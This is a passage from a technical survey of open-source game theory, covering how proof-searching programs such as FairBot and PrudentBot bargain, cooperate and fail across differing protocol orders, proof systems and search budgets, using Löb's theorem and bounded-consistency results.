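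Each program tests one protocol and then the other. If PA proves that the counterpart adopts the protocol being tested, the program adopts it and stops. If both searches fail, it adopts neither. Such a program has three possible actions, and the definition in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* requires one formula for each action, with a proof that exactly one of the formulas is true.

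Here *a*(P) means "A adopts P", *b*(Q) means "B adopts Q", and so on. If both programs test P first, their code implies *a*(P) ↔ □*b*(P) and *b*(P) ↔ □*a*(P). These are the equivalences for two FairBots, so both programs adopt P.

Now suppose A tests P first and B tests Q first. Their code gives:

- *a*(P) ↔ □*b*(P)
- *a*(Q) ↔ ¬□*b*(P) ∧ □*b*(Q)
- *b*(Q) ↔ □*a*(Q)
- *b*(P) ↔ ¬□*a*(Q) ∧ □*a*(P)

A first searches for a proof of *b*(P). By the last line, PA could prove *b*(P) only if it could also prove ¬□*a*(Q), the statement that B's first search fails. PA can't prove that if it is consistent, so A's first search fails, and B's fails for the same reason. A then searches for a proof of *b*(Q). By the third line, B adopts Q only if its first search succeeds. That search fails, so *b*(Q) is false, and PA, being sound, doesn't prove it. B's second search fails in the same way, so neither program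 adopts anything.

Moving the second search to PA+1 doesn't help them, for the same reason it doesn't help when LaVictoire's programs list the two efficient deals in different orders. PA+1 proves that B's first search failed, and therefore that B does not adopt Q.

Two programs that test one deal per step, each time in a stronger system, agree at the first step at which they both test the same deal. Their lists have to match at some step but don't have to be identical. For example, if A tests P, Q, Q and B tests Q, P, Q, both test Q at the third step. The system for that step proves that all the earlier searches failed, and by Löb's theorem, both programs then adopt Q. If A instead keeps testing P, Q, P, Q and B keeps testing Q, P, Q, P, they never agree, because they test different deals at every step.

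### Drawing orders from two bags

One commenter proposed leaving that match to chance. Each designer fills a bag with orders of the deals that the other designer might also think of. The program then works in two stages:

1. It draws an order from its bag and searches in PA+1 for a proof that the counterpart settles on the same order. If that fails, it puts the order back, draws again and searches in PA+2, and so on.
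2. If the programs settle on an order in PA+*n*, they test its first deal in PA+(*n*+1), its second in PA+(*n*+2), and so on, skipping the deals they find unacceptable.

If the bags overlap, the chance that the programs have not matched falls exponentially with the number of draws, though the commenter admitted that it may fall slowly. If each bag holds three orders and two are shared, the programs draw the same order with probability 2/9, and the chance of ten failures in a row is about 8%. If each bag holds 100 orders and only one is shared, the probability of a match is 1 in 10,000 per draw, and the programs need about 46,000 draws for a 99% chance of success.

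Another commenter asked why the programs shouldn't choose an order at random in one step, since LaVictoire already assumes a shared source of random numbers for lotteries. The first commenter replied that sharing random numbers isn't enough, because the programs must also interpret them in the same way. If a shared coin flip lands heads, and A's code takes heads to mean "test (3, 2) first" while B's code takes it to mean "test (2, 3) first", the programs will again test the deals in opposite orders.

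The contents of the bags also depend on what the designers want. When both programs are generous, the order decides who gets the extra point. A's designer then has a reason to include only orders that begin with (3, 2), and B's designer only orders that begin with (2, 3). If both do this, the bags have no orders in common.

Jessica Taylor's suggestion removes this incentive. A program accepts only deals in which neither side gets more than it would at the program's own fairness point. If A regards (2, 3) as fair and B regards (3, 2) as fair, the only deal on the list that both accept is (2, 2), so the designers have nothing to gain from the order. But the programs also lose everything they could have gained from their generosity. A commenter gave the example of two people dividing a dollar, each of whom offers all of it to the other. Under this rule, neither would get any of it. He preferred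 to treat (2, 2) as the start of another round, restricted to deals that both find at least as good. He hadn't worked out the details, but thought that each program should look for a proof that they will settle on a deal it likes at least as much as (2, 2). Someone replied that they saw no obvious way to express the second round in the programs' logic. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) later studied this general kind of renegotiation and found that it guarantees each player at least a certain payoff, even if the players don't coordinate on a specific improvement.

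### A list of areas

A different proposal has the programs share a list of numbers instead of a list of deals. The list contains *m* areas in decreasing order and ends in 0. The area of a deal is the product of its two payoffs, which the Nash solution maximises. Each program names a payoff for itself, and both get 0 if the two payoffs aren't feasible together. Each program also has a fairness curve, which sets the most it will let the other program get for each payoff of its own.

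Take the usual example, in which A regards (3, 2) as fair and B regards (2, 3) as fair, and let the areas be 6, 4 and 0. Under the flat rule, A never lets B have more than 2. The deal on A's curve with area 6 is (3, 2), and the one with area 4 is (2, 2). A goes through these searches:

| System | Payoff A would name | What A must prove about B's payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | 9 | at most 2, and feasible with 9 | impossible, since A can't get 9 |
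| PA+2 | 4.5 | at most 2, and feasible with 4.5 | impossible, since A can't get 4.5 |
| PA+3 | 3 | exactly 2 | no proof |
| PA+4 | 3 | exactly 2 | no proof |
| PA+5 | 2 | at most 2, and feasible with 2 | proof found |

B runs the same searches with the roles swapped. In PA+5, each program names 2 if it can prove that the other names a suitable payoff. Löb's theorem therefore applies, and the programs reach (2, 2), the same deal as in LaVictoire's algorithm.

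The first three searches are for generous programs and test whether A could get 3/1, 3/2 or 3/3 of the payoff it considers fair for itself. Suppose instead that A regards (2, 3) as fair and B regards (3, 2) as fair, so each claims only 2. With five areas, the multiples are 5/1, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and 5/5, so each program would name 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 in turn. The first three payoffs are impossible, but at the fourth step both programs name 2.5 and share the whole surplus equally. LaVictoire's algorithm would have given the extra point to one of them, and Taylor's rule to neither.

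The commenter suggested spacing the areas evenly, so that the designers need to agree only on the largest area and *m*. The number of areas affects how much the programs lose. With areas 6, 3 and 0, two programs that favour themselves end up at (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 2), because the list contains nothing between 6 and 3. As *m* grows, the result approaches the point where the two fairness curves cross. If both programs are so generous that the curves don't cross within the feasible set, the result approaches the largest feasible multiple of what each program claims.

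This scheme tolerates some differences that would make a list of deals fail. Suppose A uses the areas 6, 4 and 0 while B uses 6, 3 and 0. In PA+5, A is ready to name 2 and B is ready to name 1.5. Since (2, 1.5) is feasible and neither program exceeds the other's limit, the proofs still succeed. B gets half a point less because of its coarser list, but A's payoff is unaffected.

A difference in the *number* of areas is more serious. Suppose A keeps 6, 4 and 0, but B uses 6, 4, 3 and 0. B has one more multiple to test, so it is ready to name 2 only in PA+6, while A is ready in PA+5. For A's search to succeed, PA+5 would have to prove that B's search in PA+5 fails, which it can't. A runs out of areas and falls back on its original claim of 3. B then finds no proof that A names 2 or less, and also claims 3. The claims are infeasible together, so both programs get 0.

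### Announcing what counts as fair

The area scheme extends to three or more programs if each sets a separate limit for each of the others. For more general views of fairness, the same commenter suggested that the programs tell each other beforehand which outcomes they consider fair.

Each program computes the feasible outcome with the largest product of payoffs among those that everyone considers fair. If the sets of fair outcomes are convex, meaning that any lottery between two fair outcomes is also fair, there is only one such outcome. The program searches for a proof in PA that the result will be fair by its own standard. If it finds one, it names its payoff in the outcome it computed. Otherwise it names 0.

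In the example, the chosen outcome is (2, 2), and each program's code lets it name only 2 or 0. Under the flat rule, A objects only if B gets more than 2, so A can read the proof it needs directly from B's code. The argument isn't circular, and a single search in PA is enough. But the programs avoid the sequence of searches by sharing in advance exactly the information that those searches were meant to make unnecessary.

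No general procedure can work out from arbitrary code which outcomes a program would accept, so programs may lack this information even when they can read each other's source code. A FairBot needs to prove only one fact about its counterpart, whereas this scheme needs a complete description of the counterpart's standard in a form the program can use.

### Random draws weighted by payoff

Another comment, crediting a conversation with Alex Mennen, proposes giving each program its own random list of deals. The designer draws the list in advance from the deals the program accepts and writes it into the code. The probability of drawing a deal is proportional to *e*^(*Ku*), where *u* is the program's own payoff in the deal and *K* sets how strongly the draws favour high payoffs.

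The program numbers its draws from 0. At draw *i*, it searches PA+*i* for a proof of CIMCIC's condition, that if it does its part in the deal, the counterpart does too. If it finds a proof, it does its part. Otherwise, it moves to the next draw. When the draws run out, it plays its default.

The two programs draw a given deal at the same step with a probability proportional to *e*^(*K*ᴬ*u*ᴬ + *K*ᴮ*u*ᴮ), where the superscripts mark each program's own values. Among the deals that both accept, this probability is largest for the deal that gives each program the most the other allows, which is (2, 2) in the example.

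To see what *K* does, suppose the candidate deals are (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), and each program favours itself as before. Both then accept (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5).

| *K* for both programs | Chance of both drawing (2, 2) at a given step | How much likelier than both drawing (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 19 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 148 times |

A large *K* makes the better deal much more likely to come first, but the programs then need far more draws, each with a stronger proof system. The comment assumes very long lists anyway.

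Designers can also raise *K* to seek a better deal for themselves, so the incentive to favour oneself has moved from the order of the list to the weights. Suppose both programs are generous and accept (3, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 2), the only candidates. If both set *K* to 1, they draw the same deal at about 29% of steps, and the two efficient deals are equally likely. If A's designer raises *K* to 5, a match on A's favourite deal becomes about 55 times as likely as a match on B's. If B's designer also raises *K* to 5, the two matches become equally likely again, but the programs draw the same deal at only 1.3% of steps.

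The comment adds the condition that a program's output must identify a single deal. It calls this condition injectivity and credits it to a draft by someone named Quinn. A small example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose that at some step A tests the deal (*a*, *b*) while B tests (*a*′, *b*), so B's action is *b* in both deals. Suppose also that *b* occurs nowhere else in B's list. Let S be the system for this step. For simplicity, let each program search for a proof of the other's action, as a FairBot does.

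If A's search succeeded, S would prove that B does *b*. B does *b* only if S proves that A does *a*′, so S would prove that that proof exists. S can also verify that A's search succeeded and that A therefore does *a* rather than *a*′. S would therefore prove its own inconsistency.

The system for the next step has an axiom that S is consistent. That isn't enough to show that A's search failed, because a consistent system can still falsely prove that it is inconsistent. So B can't prove that A reaches the next step, and the programs miss an agreement there even if both test the same deal. If *b* belonged to only one deal, a successful search by A would mean that S was inconsistent, which the axiom rules out.

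Each program could output the whole deal along with its action. A comment on *A Closer Look at Modal Bargaining Agents* suggests identifying the deal by the stage at which its payoff becomes provable. At stage *n*, the program checks whether PA proves that a certain payoff can be proved guaranteed at level *n* but not at level *n* − 1. The commenter hadn't tested the idea. If the levels stand for the systems PA+*n*, the check would need a stronger system than PA, since PA can't prove that anything is unprovable in those systems.

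### What the programs still share

Each scheme removes something from the prior agreement, but none removes all of it.

| Scheme | The programs must share | The programs may differ in |
|---|---|---|
| LaVictoire's numbered list | the deals, their order, and the proof system for each number | their fairness points |
| Orders drawn from two bags | the deals, at least one order, and the proof system for each draw | the other orders and the sequence of draws |
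| List of areas | the number of areas, the sequence of tests, and the proof system for each test | their fairness curves and, within limits, the areas themselves |
| Announced fairness | each other's full standard of fairness, and the rule that selects an outcome | how they are written |
| Weighted random draws | the candidate deals, and the proof system for each draw | their draws, weights and fairness points |

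The weighted draws don't need a common set of candidate deals if each program instead looks for a proof that its action earns at least the payoff it drew. When the agreed outcome is a lottery, as (2, 2) is, all five schemes also need random numbers that both programs interpret the same way.

Every scheme except announced fairness relies on both programs using the same proof system at the same step. The two programs with three and four areas got 0 only because one of them was a step behind.

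### Features of the environment or prior agreements?

The commenter who suggested announcing fairness standards asked what harm it would do, since the programs already had to agree on a list of areas and a source of random numbers.

The reply distinguished information available in the programs' environment from facts about a particular program. The aim was for everything the programs share to be in the environment, whoever built them, so that each program only has to deduce facts about the other. Two FairBots meet this standard, since they can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. A natural order of payoffs or a natural list of areas might also meet it, if it is a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Generating random bits together could count as an action that the environment offers.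 But a counterpart's full standard of fairness is specific to that program, and describing it might take an infinite amount of information.

This distinction is reasonable, because two designers who have never met could both calculate the largest product of payoffs from the game itself, but not what the other thinks is fair. The same distinction gives the area scheme an advantage over a numbered list of deals. In the example, (2, 3) and (3, 2) are mirror images, so the payoffs give no reason to test one before the other. Any rule that breaks the tie, such as starting with the first player's favourite, is a convention. A list of areas needs no such rule because both deals have area 6.

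Even so, the reply overstates how much the environment supplies. Nothing about the game makes three areas more natural than four or a hundred. Even if the environment includes a coin, it doesn't determine what heads means. The numbering of the proof systems isn't obvious either. In this discussion alone, LaVictoire's algorithm starts in PA+1, while the program with weighted draws starts in PA. Designers who each chose the numbering that seemed natural to them could therefore end up a step apart. A Schelling point might still settle these details among people with similar training, but that would depend on their shared habits, and the example that motivated the project was a human-made AI meeting an alien one.

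### Enforcement and fairness

A commenter on the 2010 puzzle thought that research on such programs contains two independent problems: enforcement (making sure each side does its part) and fairness (choosing what the parts should be). With a good method of enforcement, such as copy-matching or Löb's theorem, designers can implement almost any idea of fairness. He thought fairness was hard enough to deserve separate study, especially when the players can't transfer payoffs to each other as they could with money.

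The constructions so far support half of this view, since the same five-line proof enforces whichever deal both programs search for but doesn't select one. Applying a standard of fairness repeatedly doesn't select a deal either. The method in *Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining* can leave several efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be improved on for everyone. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter proposed applying the players' fairness standards again to those outcomes until nothing changed. The reply was that the method relies on each player being able to rule out outcomes through its own actions. Once only efficient outcomes remain, the players can no longer do this, because moving from one to another may require both of them to change their actions.

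But the two problems don't cover everything. The programs that tested P and Q in opposite orders didn't disagree about fairness, since the two protocols were equally good for each program. Their method of enforcement would also have worked if they had started with the same protocol. They failed because neither could prove which protocol the other would adopt, and a better theory of fairness wouldn't have changed that.

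## Programs that use different proof systems

Most of the bargaining schemes above fail if the two programs use different proof systems at the same step. Two FairBots that consider a single proposal are much more tolerant of such differences.

Suppose A searches for proofs in a system S and B searches in a system T. Write □ᴬ*p* for the arithmetical sentence "S proves *p*" and □ᴮ*p* for "T proves *p*", and keep □ for provability in PA. The programs' code now gives:

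- *a* ↔ □ᴬ*b*
- *b* ↔ □ᴮ*a*

Barasz and colleagues remark that two FairBots can cooperate without sharing a proof system if their systems have a suitable common part, but they don't write out a proof. If the common part is PA, the earlier proof needs only one extra step. Assume PA can verify that S and T both contain it, so that PA proves □*p* → □ᴬ*p* and □*p* → □ᴮ*p* for every sentence *p*. Then PA proves:

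1. □ᴬ*b* → *a* and □ᴮ*a* → *b*, from the two programs' code.
2. □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (□*a* ∧ □*b*), as before.
3. (□*a* ∧ □*b*) → (□ᴮ*a* ∧ □ᴬ*b*), because T and S contain PA.
4. □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (*a* ∧ *b*), from lines 1 to 3.
5. *a* ∧ *b*, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves *b*, so does S, and A accepts. Since PA proves *a*, so does T, and B accepts.

For example, suppose A searches for proofs in PA and B searches in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. ZF is about sets, so B translates each statement about numbers into one about sets, with 0 as the empty set and each later number as the set of all smaller ones. ZF proves the translation of every axiom of PA. Only the induction axioms are difficult, because there are infinitely many of them, one for each property that PA can express. ZF proves them all by the same method. It proves that the numbers with the given property form a set, and that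 any set containing 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. PA can verify that this method always works, so it proves □*p* → □ᴮ*p*, and the two programs accept each other.

ZF is much stronger than PA and even proves that PA is consistent. A and B still agree with each other, because PA already proves everything they need, but they can treat other programs differently. Suppose a third program accepts unless it finds a contradiction in PA. B accepts this program because ZF proves that the search fails, while A declines because PA can't prove this.

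Two FairBots can accept each other even when their proof systems contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of PA+1 and a system that adds to PA the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. If PA is consistent, so is the second system, because PA can't refute the added axiom. A FairBot that uses one system accepts a FairBot that uses the other because both systems contain PA.

### How much a program must know about the other's system

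Logicians study pairs of proof systems using formulas with two boxes, one for each system. According to *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2025), which principles are valid depends heavily on how the two systems are related, although some hold for every pair. One of these is that each system can check a finished calculation, and FairBots can use it to agree.

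A FairBot accepts only after it finds a proof. If S contains PA, it therefore proves:

1. *a* → □ᴮ*a*, because A's acceptance is the result of a finite calculation, which T can reproduce.
2. □ᴮ*a* → *b*, from B's code.
3. □ᴬ*b* → *a*, from A's code.
4. □ᴬ*b* → *b*, from lines 1 to 3.
5. *b*, by Löb's theorem for S.

So A finds its proof and accepts. T can reproduce the calculation that led A to accept, so T proves *a* and B accepts too.

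The last line applies Löb's theorem to S instead of PA. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem for any theory T whose notion of provability satisfies D2 and D3. That version also allows a separate base theory for reasoning about what T proves.

This argument requires very little of B's system, which could even be Robinson's arithmetic. Robinson's arithmetic has only seven axioms and no induction, but it can reproduce any finite calculation. To establish line 1, S only needs to prove that T proves those seven axioms, which it can do by checking seven finished proofs.

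However, A must be able to read B's proof system. Suppose B sends each candidate proof to an outside service and accepts if the service approves it. If A can't see how the service works, S can't prove that a correct proof of *a* would make B accept. A finds no proof and declines. If the service is reliable, B also declines, because no correct proof can show that A accepts.

The programs must also describe the game in compatible ways. Different descriptions cause no trouble if PA proves them equivalent, as with numbers and their translations into sets. But suppose, for simplicity, that both programs search for proofs in PA. A outputs 1 to accept and 0 to decline, but B's designer mixes up the two outputs. B then accepts if it finds a proof that A outputs 0, so *b* ↔ □¬*a* holds instead of *b* ↔ □*a*.

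If PA proved ¬*a*, B would accept. PA could verify this, so A would accept too, and PA would prove *a*, making PA inconsistent. So if PA is sound, B finds no proof and declines. A also declines, outputting 0 only because its search fails. B would have treated that output as acceptance, but PA can't prove that A will produce it.

### When one system is unsound

The proof of agreement doesn't assume that either system is sound, but each program's safety depends on its own system. Suppose A uses the system from the earlier example, which adds the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Another designer can exploit A by submitting a program that accepts only if it finds a contradiction in PA. A's system proves that such a contradiction exists and that the program will therefore accept, so A accepts. The other program never finds one, so it never accepts. If refusal counts as defection in the Prisoner's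 Dilemma, A's designer gets 0 and the other designer gets 3.

This trick relies on an unlimited search. As shown earlier, a consistent system can't be wrong about what a program does if that program always halts. If the other program stopped looking for a contradiction after a fixed number of symbols, A's system could reproduce the entire search and prove that the search fails. The false axiom implies that a contradiction exists but sets no limit on the length of its proof.

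An inconsistent proof system is dangerous to the program that uses it, even against programs that halt. The system proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", so a FairBot using it with a large enough budget would cooperate with anyone. A counterpart whose own system is sound still can't be exploited. Duclaux and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that all programs use one sound system.

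### Stopping at the first proof or disproof

A FairBot looks only for a proof that its counterpart accepts. Looking for a proof that the counterpart declines at the same time, and stopping as soon as either proof is found, can prevent two programs from agreeing, even if they use the same axioms.

J. Barkley Rosser used this kind of search to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) defines a sentence *p* as Rosser-provable, written □ᴿ*p* here, if it has a proof that comes before any proof of ¬*p*. As *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* points out, a consistent system proves exactly the sentences that are Rosser-provable in it, because no sentence has both a proof and a disproof. A program that stops at the first result therefore finds the same proofs of acceptance as a FairBot. But PA can't prove its own consistency,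 so it can't prove in general that □*p* implies □ᴿ*p*.

PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. It has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and it can prove that none of the finitely many strings before that proof is a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore come after the proof of 0 ≠ 1 and would not count as a Rosser proof. So PA proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1), and hence □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held for Rosser provability, PA would also prove 0 = 1.

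D1 still holds for Rosser provability if PA is consistent, so D2 or D3 must fail. *Visibility Theory* (2026) reports that it was long unclear which fails, or whether both do. An exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* is to explain why we should expect D2 to fail. If *p* → *q* and *p* both have early proofs, the proof of *q* that combines them is longer and comes later, and PA can't rule out that a disproof of *q* comes first.

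This matters when such a program meets a copy of itself. Its code gives *a* ↔ □ᴿ*a*, whereas an ordinary FairBot's code gives *a* ↔ □*a*. As before, 0 = 0 solves the ordinary equivalence and 0 = 1 does not, so the ordinary FairBot accepts. Both sentences solve the Rosser version, because PA proves □ᴿ(0 = 0) and refutes □ᴿ(0 = 1), so that equivalence is consistent with both acceptance and refusal.

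A Rosser-type Henkin sentence is a sentence equivalent to its own Rosser provability. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) describes Kurahashi's result that there are such sentences that the system neither proves nor refutes under some standard definitions of "proof", but not under others. If *a* is one of these undecided sentences, the program finds neither a proof nor a refutation and declines its own copy. Even if the system decides *a*, it may refute it. So the outcome can depend on details such as the order in which the program examines proofs.

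### PrudentBot and the check in PA+1

Another problem arises when a program accepts only if some search has failed, because its counterpart then has to prove that the search fails. PrudentBot handles one case of this by using a stronger proof system. Barasz and colleagues designed it to defect against CooperateBot, which FairBot fails to do. PrudentBot cooperates if two searches both succeed:

- PA proves that the counterpart cooperates with PrudentBot.
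- PA+1 proves that the counterpart defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as long as PA is sound. The second excludes programs that cooperate with everyone, such as CooperateBot, which fails the condition because it cooperates with DefectBot.

FairBot should pass the second test, since it defects against DefectBot. But it defects only because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. As shown earlier, PA+1 can prove that this search fails, but PA can't. If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA, it would therefore defect against FairBot. It would also defect against a copy of itself, which likewise defects against DefectBot only after a search in PA fails.

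When PrudentBot runs its second check in PA+1, its match against FairBot reduces to a match between two FairBots. Let *f* mean "FairBot cooperates" and *p* mean "PrudentBot cooperates". FairBot's code gives *f* ↔ □*p*. PrudentBot cooperates exactly when □*f* holds and PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 has a finite proof of that defection, which PA can check, so PA proves that the second condition is met. This leaves *p* ↔ □*f*, and by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

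| Counterpart | PA proves that it cooperates with PrudentBot | PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | no | yes | defects |
| CooperateBot | yes | no | defects |
| FairBot | yes | yes | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | cooperates |

PrudentBot's test can fail because of differences that need not matter between two FairBots. *Is there only one FairBot?* discusses a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its counterpart cooperates. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, but PrudentBot defects against it. The variant would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved its own inconsistency, in which case PA+1 would be inconsistent. To prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would therefore have to prove its own consistency.

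A FairBot that searches in PA+1 has the same problem. It cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, but PrudentBot can't prove that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot and this FairBot therefore defect against each other, and each designer gets 1 point instead of 2.

Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot could run its second check in a much stronger system and so cooperate with more programs. This adds no risk, because its safety depends only on the first check. With the second check in PA+2, for example, it would cooperate with a FairBot that searches in PA+1. But no PA+*n* is strong enough for a FairBot that searches in ZF. That FairBot defects against DefectBot only if ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything about numbers that PA+*n* proves, so if PA+*n* proved ZF consistent, ZF would prove its own consistency.

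### Three programs at different levels

LaVictoire's puzzle about unsynchronised proof levels, mentioned earlier, involves three programs that each defect against the other two. Three such programs are easy to construct. As before, their searches are unlimited.

- **Program 0** is an ordinary FairBot that searches in PA.
- **Program 1** first looks for a contradiction in PA and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA+1 proves that its counterpart cooperates.
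- **Program 2** does the same one level higher. It looks for a contradiction in PA+1 and then searches in PA+2 for a proof that its counterpart cooperates.

Each program cooperates with its own copy. PA+1 proves that Program 1 finds no contradiction in PA, and after that search Program 1 is a FairBot that uses PA+1. Likewise, PA+2 proves that Program 2 finds no contradiction in PA+1.

When Program 0 plays against Program 1, it cooperates only if PA proves that Program 1 cooperates. That requires proving that Program 1's search for a contradiction in PA fails, which PA can't do, so Program 0 defects. PA+1 is sound, so it doesn't prove that Program 0 cooperates, and Program 1 defects too. For either program to cooperate with Program 2, its proof system would have to prove that PA+1 is consistent. Neither PA nor PA+1 can, so those matches also end in mutual defection.

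The difference in proof systems isn't enough to cause this failure. If Program 1 skipped its search for a contradiction, it would be a FairBot that uses PA+1, and it would cooperate with Program 0. Since PA is consistent, the search never changes what Program 1 does against a given counterpart's code. It changes only what PA can prove about Program 1. A program that searched for contradictions in PA and then relied on proofs in PA would defect even against its own copy, because PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that the copy cooperates, and it can't.

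Two programs with consistent proof systems S and T that contain PA can't reach agreement by proof if each waits for a search in the other's system to fail. S would have to prove that T is consistent, and T would have to prove that S is consistent. If S were inconsistent, there would be a finite proof of a contradiction in S, and T could verify it. T would then prove both that S is consistent and that S is inconsistent, so T would be inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in S, which also proves that T is consistent. S would therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent system containing PA can't do.

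One of the programs must therefore use a system that can prove the other's search fails, without the reverse being necessary. LaVictoire's bargaining algorithm arranges this by assigning a stronger system to each successive deal. A FairBot can also reach agreement with more of the three programs if it uses a stronger system, but PrudentBot may then refuse to cooperate with it:

| System the FairBot searches in | Programs it cooperates with | Does PrudentBot cooperate with it? |
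|---|---|---|
| PA | 0 | yes |
| PA+1 | 0 and 1 | only if its second check uses PA+2 or higher |
| ZF | 0, 1 and 2 | no, whichever PA+*n* it uses for the second check |

Barasz and colleagues define a similar series of programs called WaitFairBot, with one version for each level. They consider opponents whose actions depend only on what PA proves about how their counterpart behaves towards them and towards simpler programs. They state that if such an opponent defects against DefectBot, it does not reach mutual cooperation with any version of WaitFairBot above some level.

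In the discussion of the forum post by Barasz and colleagues, one commenter suggested cooperating by default with programs too complicated to analyse. Others objected that a designer could then write an obscure program that always defects. Another commenter worried that defecting by default would mean defecting against any program much smarter than yours.

The reply described ToughButFairBot, which alternates between searching for proofs that its counterpart cooperates and proofs that the counterpart defects, up to a high level. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with it, although its behaviour against some other programs is very hard to prove. ToughButFairBot acts on a proof as soon as it finds one, so if it finds one at a low level, FairBot and PrudentBot don't need to prove anything about its higher levels. This doesn't work with Programs 1 and 2, because they cooperate only after another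 search has failed.

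## Programs with different search budgets

Two programs that use the same proof system can have different limits on the length of the proofs they search for. If they are FairBots considering a single proposal, this difference is harmless as long as both limits are large enough.

Suppose FairBot A has a base budget of *m* symbols and FairBot B has one of *n* symbols, each with the usual allowance for the length of the other's code. Critch handles every such pair with one application of the bounded Löb theorem. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that A and B accept each other for all *m* and *n* greater than *k*. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of *f*(*k*) symbols, then only the two budgets need to be filled in to prove that A accepts B, and the resulting proof has about 4*f*(*k*) + 2 lg *m* + lg *n* symbols. For budgets of one million and one trillion symbols, filling them in adds about 2 × 20 + 40 = 80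 symbols.

One threshold therefore works for both programs, however far apart their budgets are. The program with the larger budget gains no advantage. Even if B can look for proofs a million times as long as A can, A still accepts only if B does.

### When a budget is too small

If A's budget is too small for the proof it needs, A declines. B is unexploitable, so it declines too, and raising B's budget doesn't help.

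This failure is safe only because a FairBot declines by default. CUPOD, an example from Critch and colleagues, cooperates unless it proves that its counterpart defects. With a budget of 10 characters, it can't write down a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0 points while DefectBot gets 3. With a budget of one billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

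Duclaux and colleagues show that in their system a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, because a proof's length includes every symbol of its conclusion. A search therefore fails if its budget is shorter than the sentence.

It is much harder to tell whether a budget is large enough. Results that Duclaux and colleagues derive from soundness alone, such as FairBot's refusal to cooperate with DefectBot, hold at every budget. But their results about successful searches hold only above thresholds that they prove exist but don't compute. This is true even of FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot, because they argue from the system's models, which doesn't show how long the proof is.

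Critch and colleagues list the missing calculation as an open problem. They want a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and a program that uses it to calculate how long each search must be. For now, designers who know both programs could write out the proof in full and count its symbols. Critch and colleagues note that if both searches then tried that proof first, the programs would agree in a tiny fraction of a second. Designers who don't know which program theirs will face can't do this, so they can't tell whether their search budget is large enough.

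### A failed search can be expensive to certify

Larger difficulties arise when a program acts because a search has failed. The other program then needs a proof that the search fails. PA can prove that a limited search in PA fails, but the proof may be too long for the other program's budget. PA cannot prove that an unlimited search in PA fails.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a self-defeating program called AntiBot, which plays against its own copy:

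```
if there is a proof, of at most k symbols, that I defect:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If a proof of at most *k* symbols showed that AntiBot defects, AntiBot would find it and cooperate. The proof would then have a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound system. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. The system can prove that AntiBot defects, but every such proof has more than *k* symbols and is longer than any string the search examined.

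So a program with budget *k* can't always certify that another search with budget *k* fails. The AntiBot example doesn't show how much longer the certificate has to be, or whether programs that weren't designed to defeat themselves have the same problem.

### The bounded consistency problem

Most of the programs considered so far search for proofs of statements that are either provable or easy to refute. "DefectBot cooperates" is a refutable statement, and the proof in PA+1 that a search for a proof of it fails used the axiom that PA is consistent. For a limited search in a system S, it is enough to show that S has no short contradictions.

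Let Con(*n*) be the sentence "S has no proof of a contradiction with at most *n* symbols". This sentence is short, since writing *n* takes only about lg *n* symbols, but its shortest proof may be long. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, proved that the shortest proof has at least *n*^ε symbols for some ε > 0. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Urquhart 2018) reports a sharper bound of *n*/(log *n*)² from a 1987 paper by Pudlák. For *n* = 1,000,000, this is about 2,500 symbols if we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors.

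Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that such lower bounds come from adapting Gödel's original proof to finite lengths. AntiBot can be used to sketch the argument:

1. If AntiBot's search succeeded, S could verify this in *e*(*k*) symbols, where *e* is the proof-expansion function, and so prove that AntiBot cooperates.
2. Together with the proof that AntiBot had found, this would give a contradiction of roughly *k* + *e*(*k*) symbols.
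3. A proof that S has no contradiction of that length would therefore show, after a few more lines, that AntiBot defects.
4. Any proof that AntiBot defects has more than *k* symbols, so the proof of consistency must have nearly that many.

If *e* is a polynomial of degree 16, as in the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, *k* + *e*(*k*) is roughly *k*¹⁶, so the lower bound from this sketch is roughly *n*^(1/16), which has the form *n*^ε.

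*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the lower bound also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If S had a single proof that Con(*n*) holds for all *n*, proving each case would take only a constant multiple of lg *n* more symbols, which is less than *n*^ε for large *n*.

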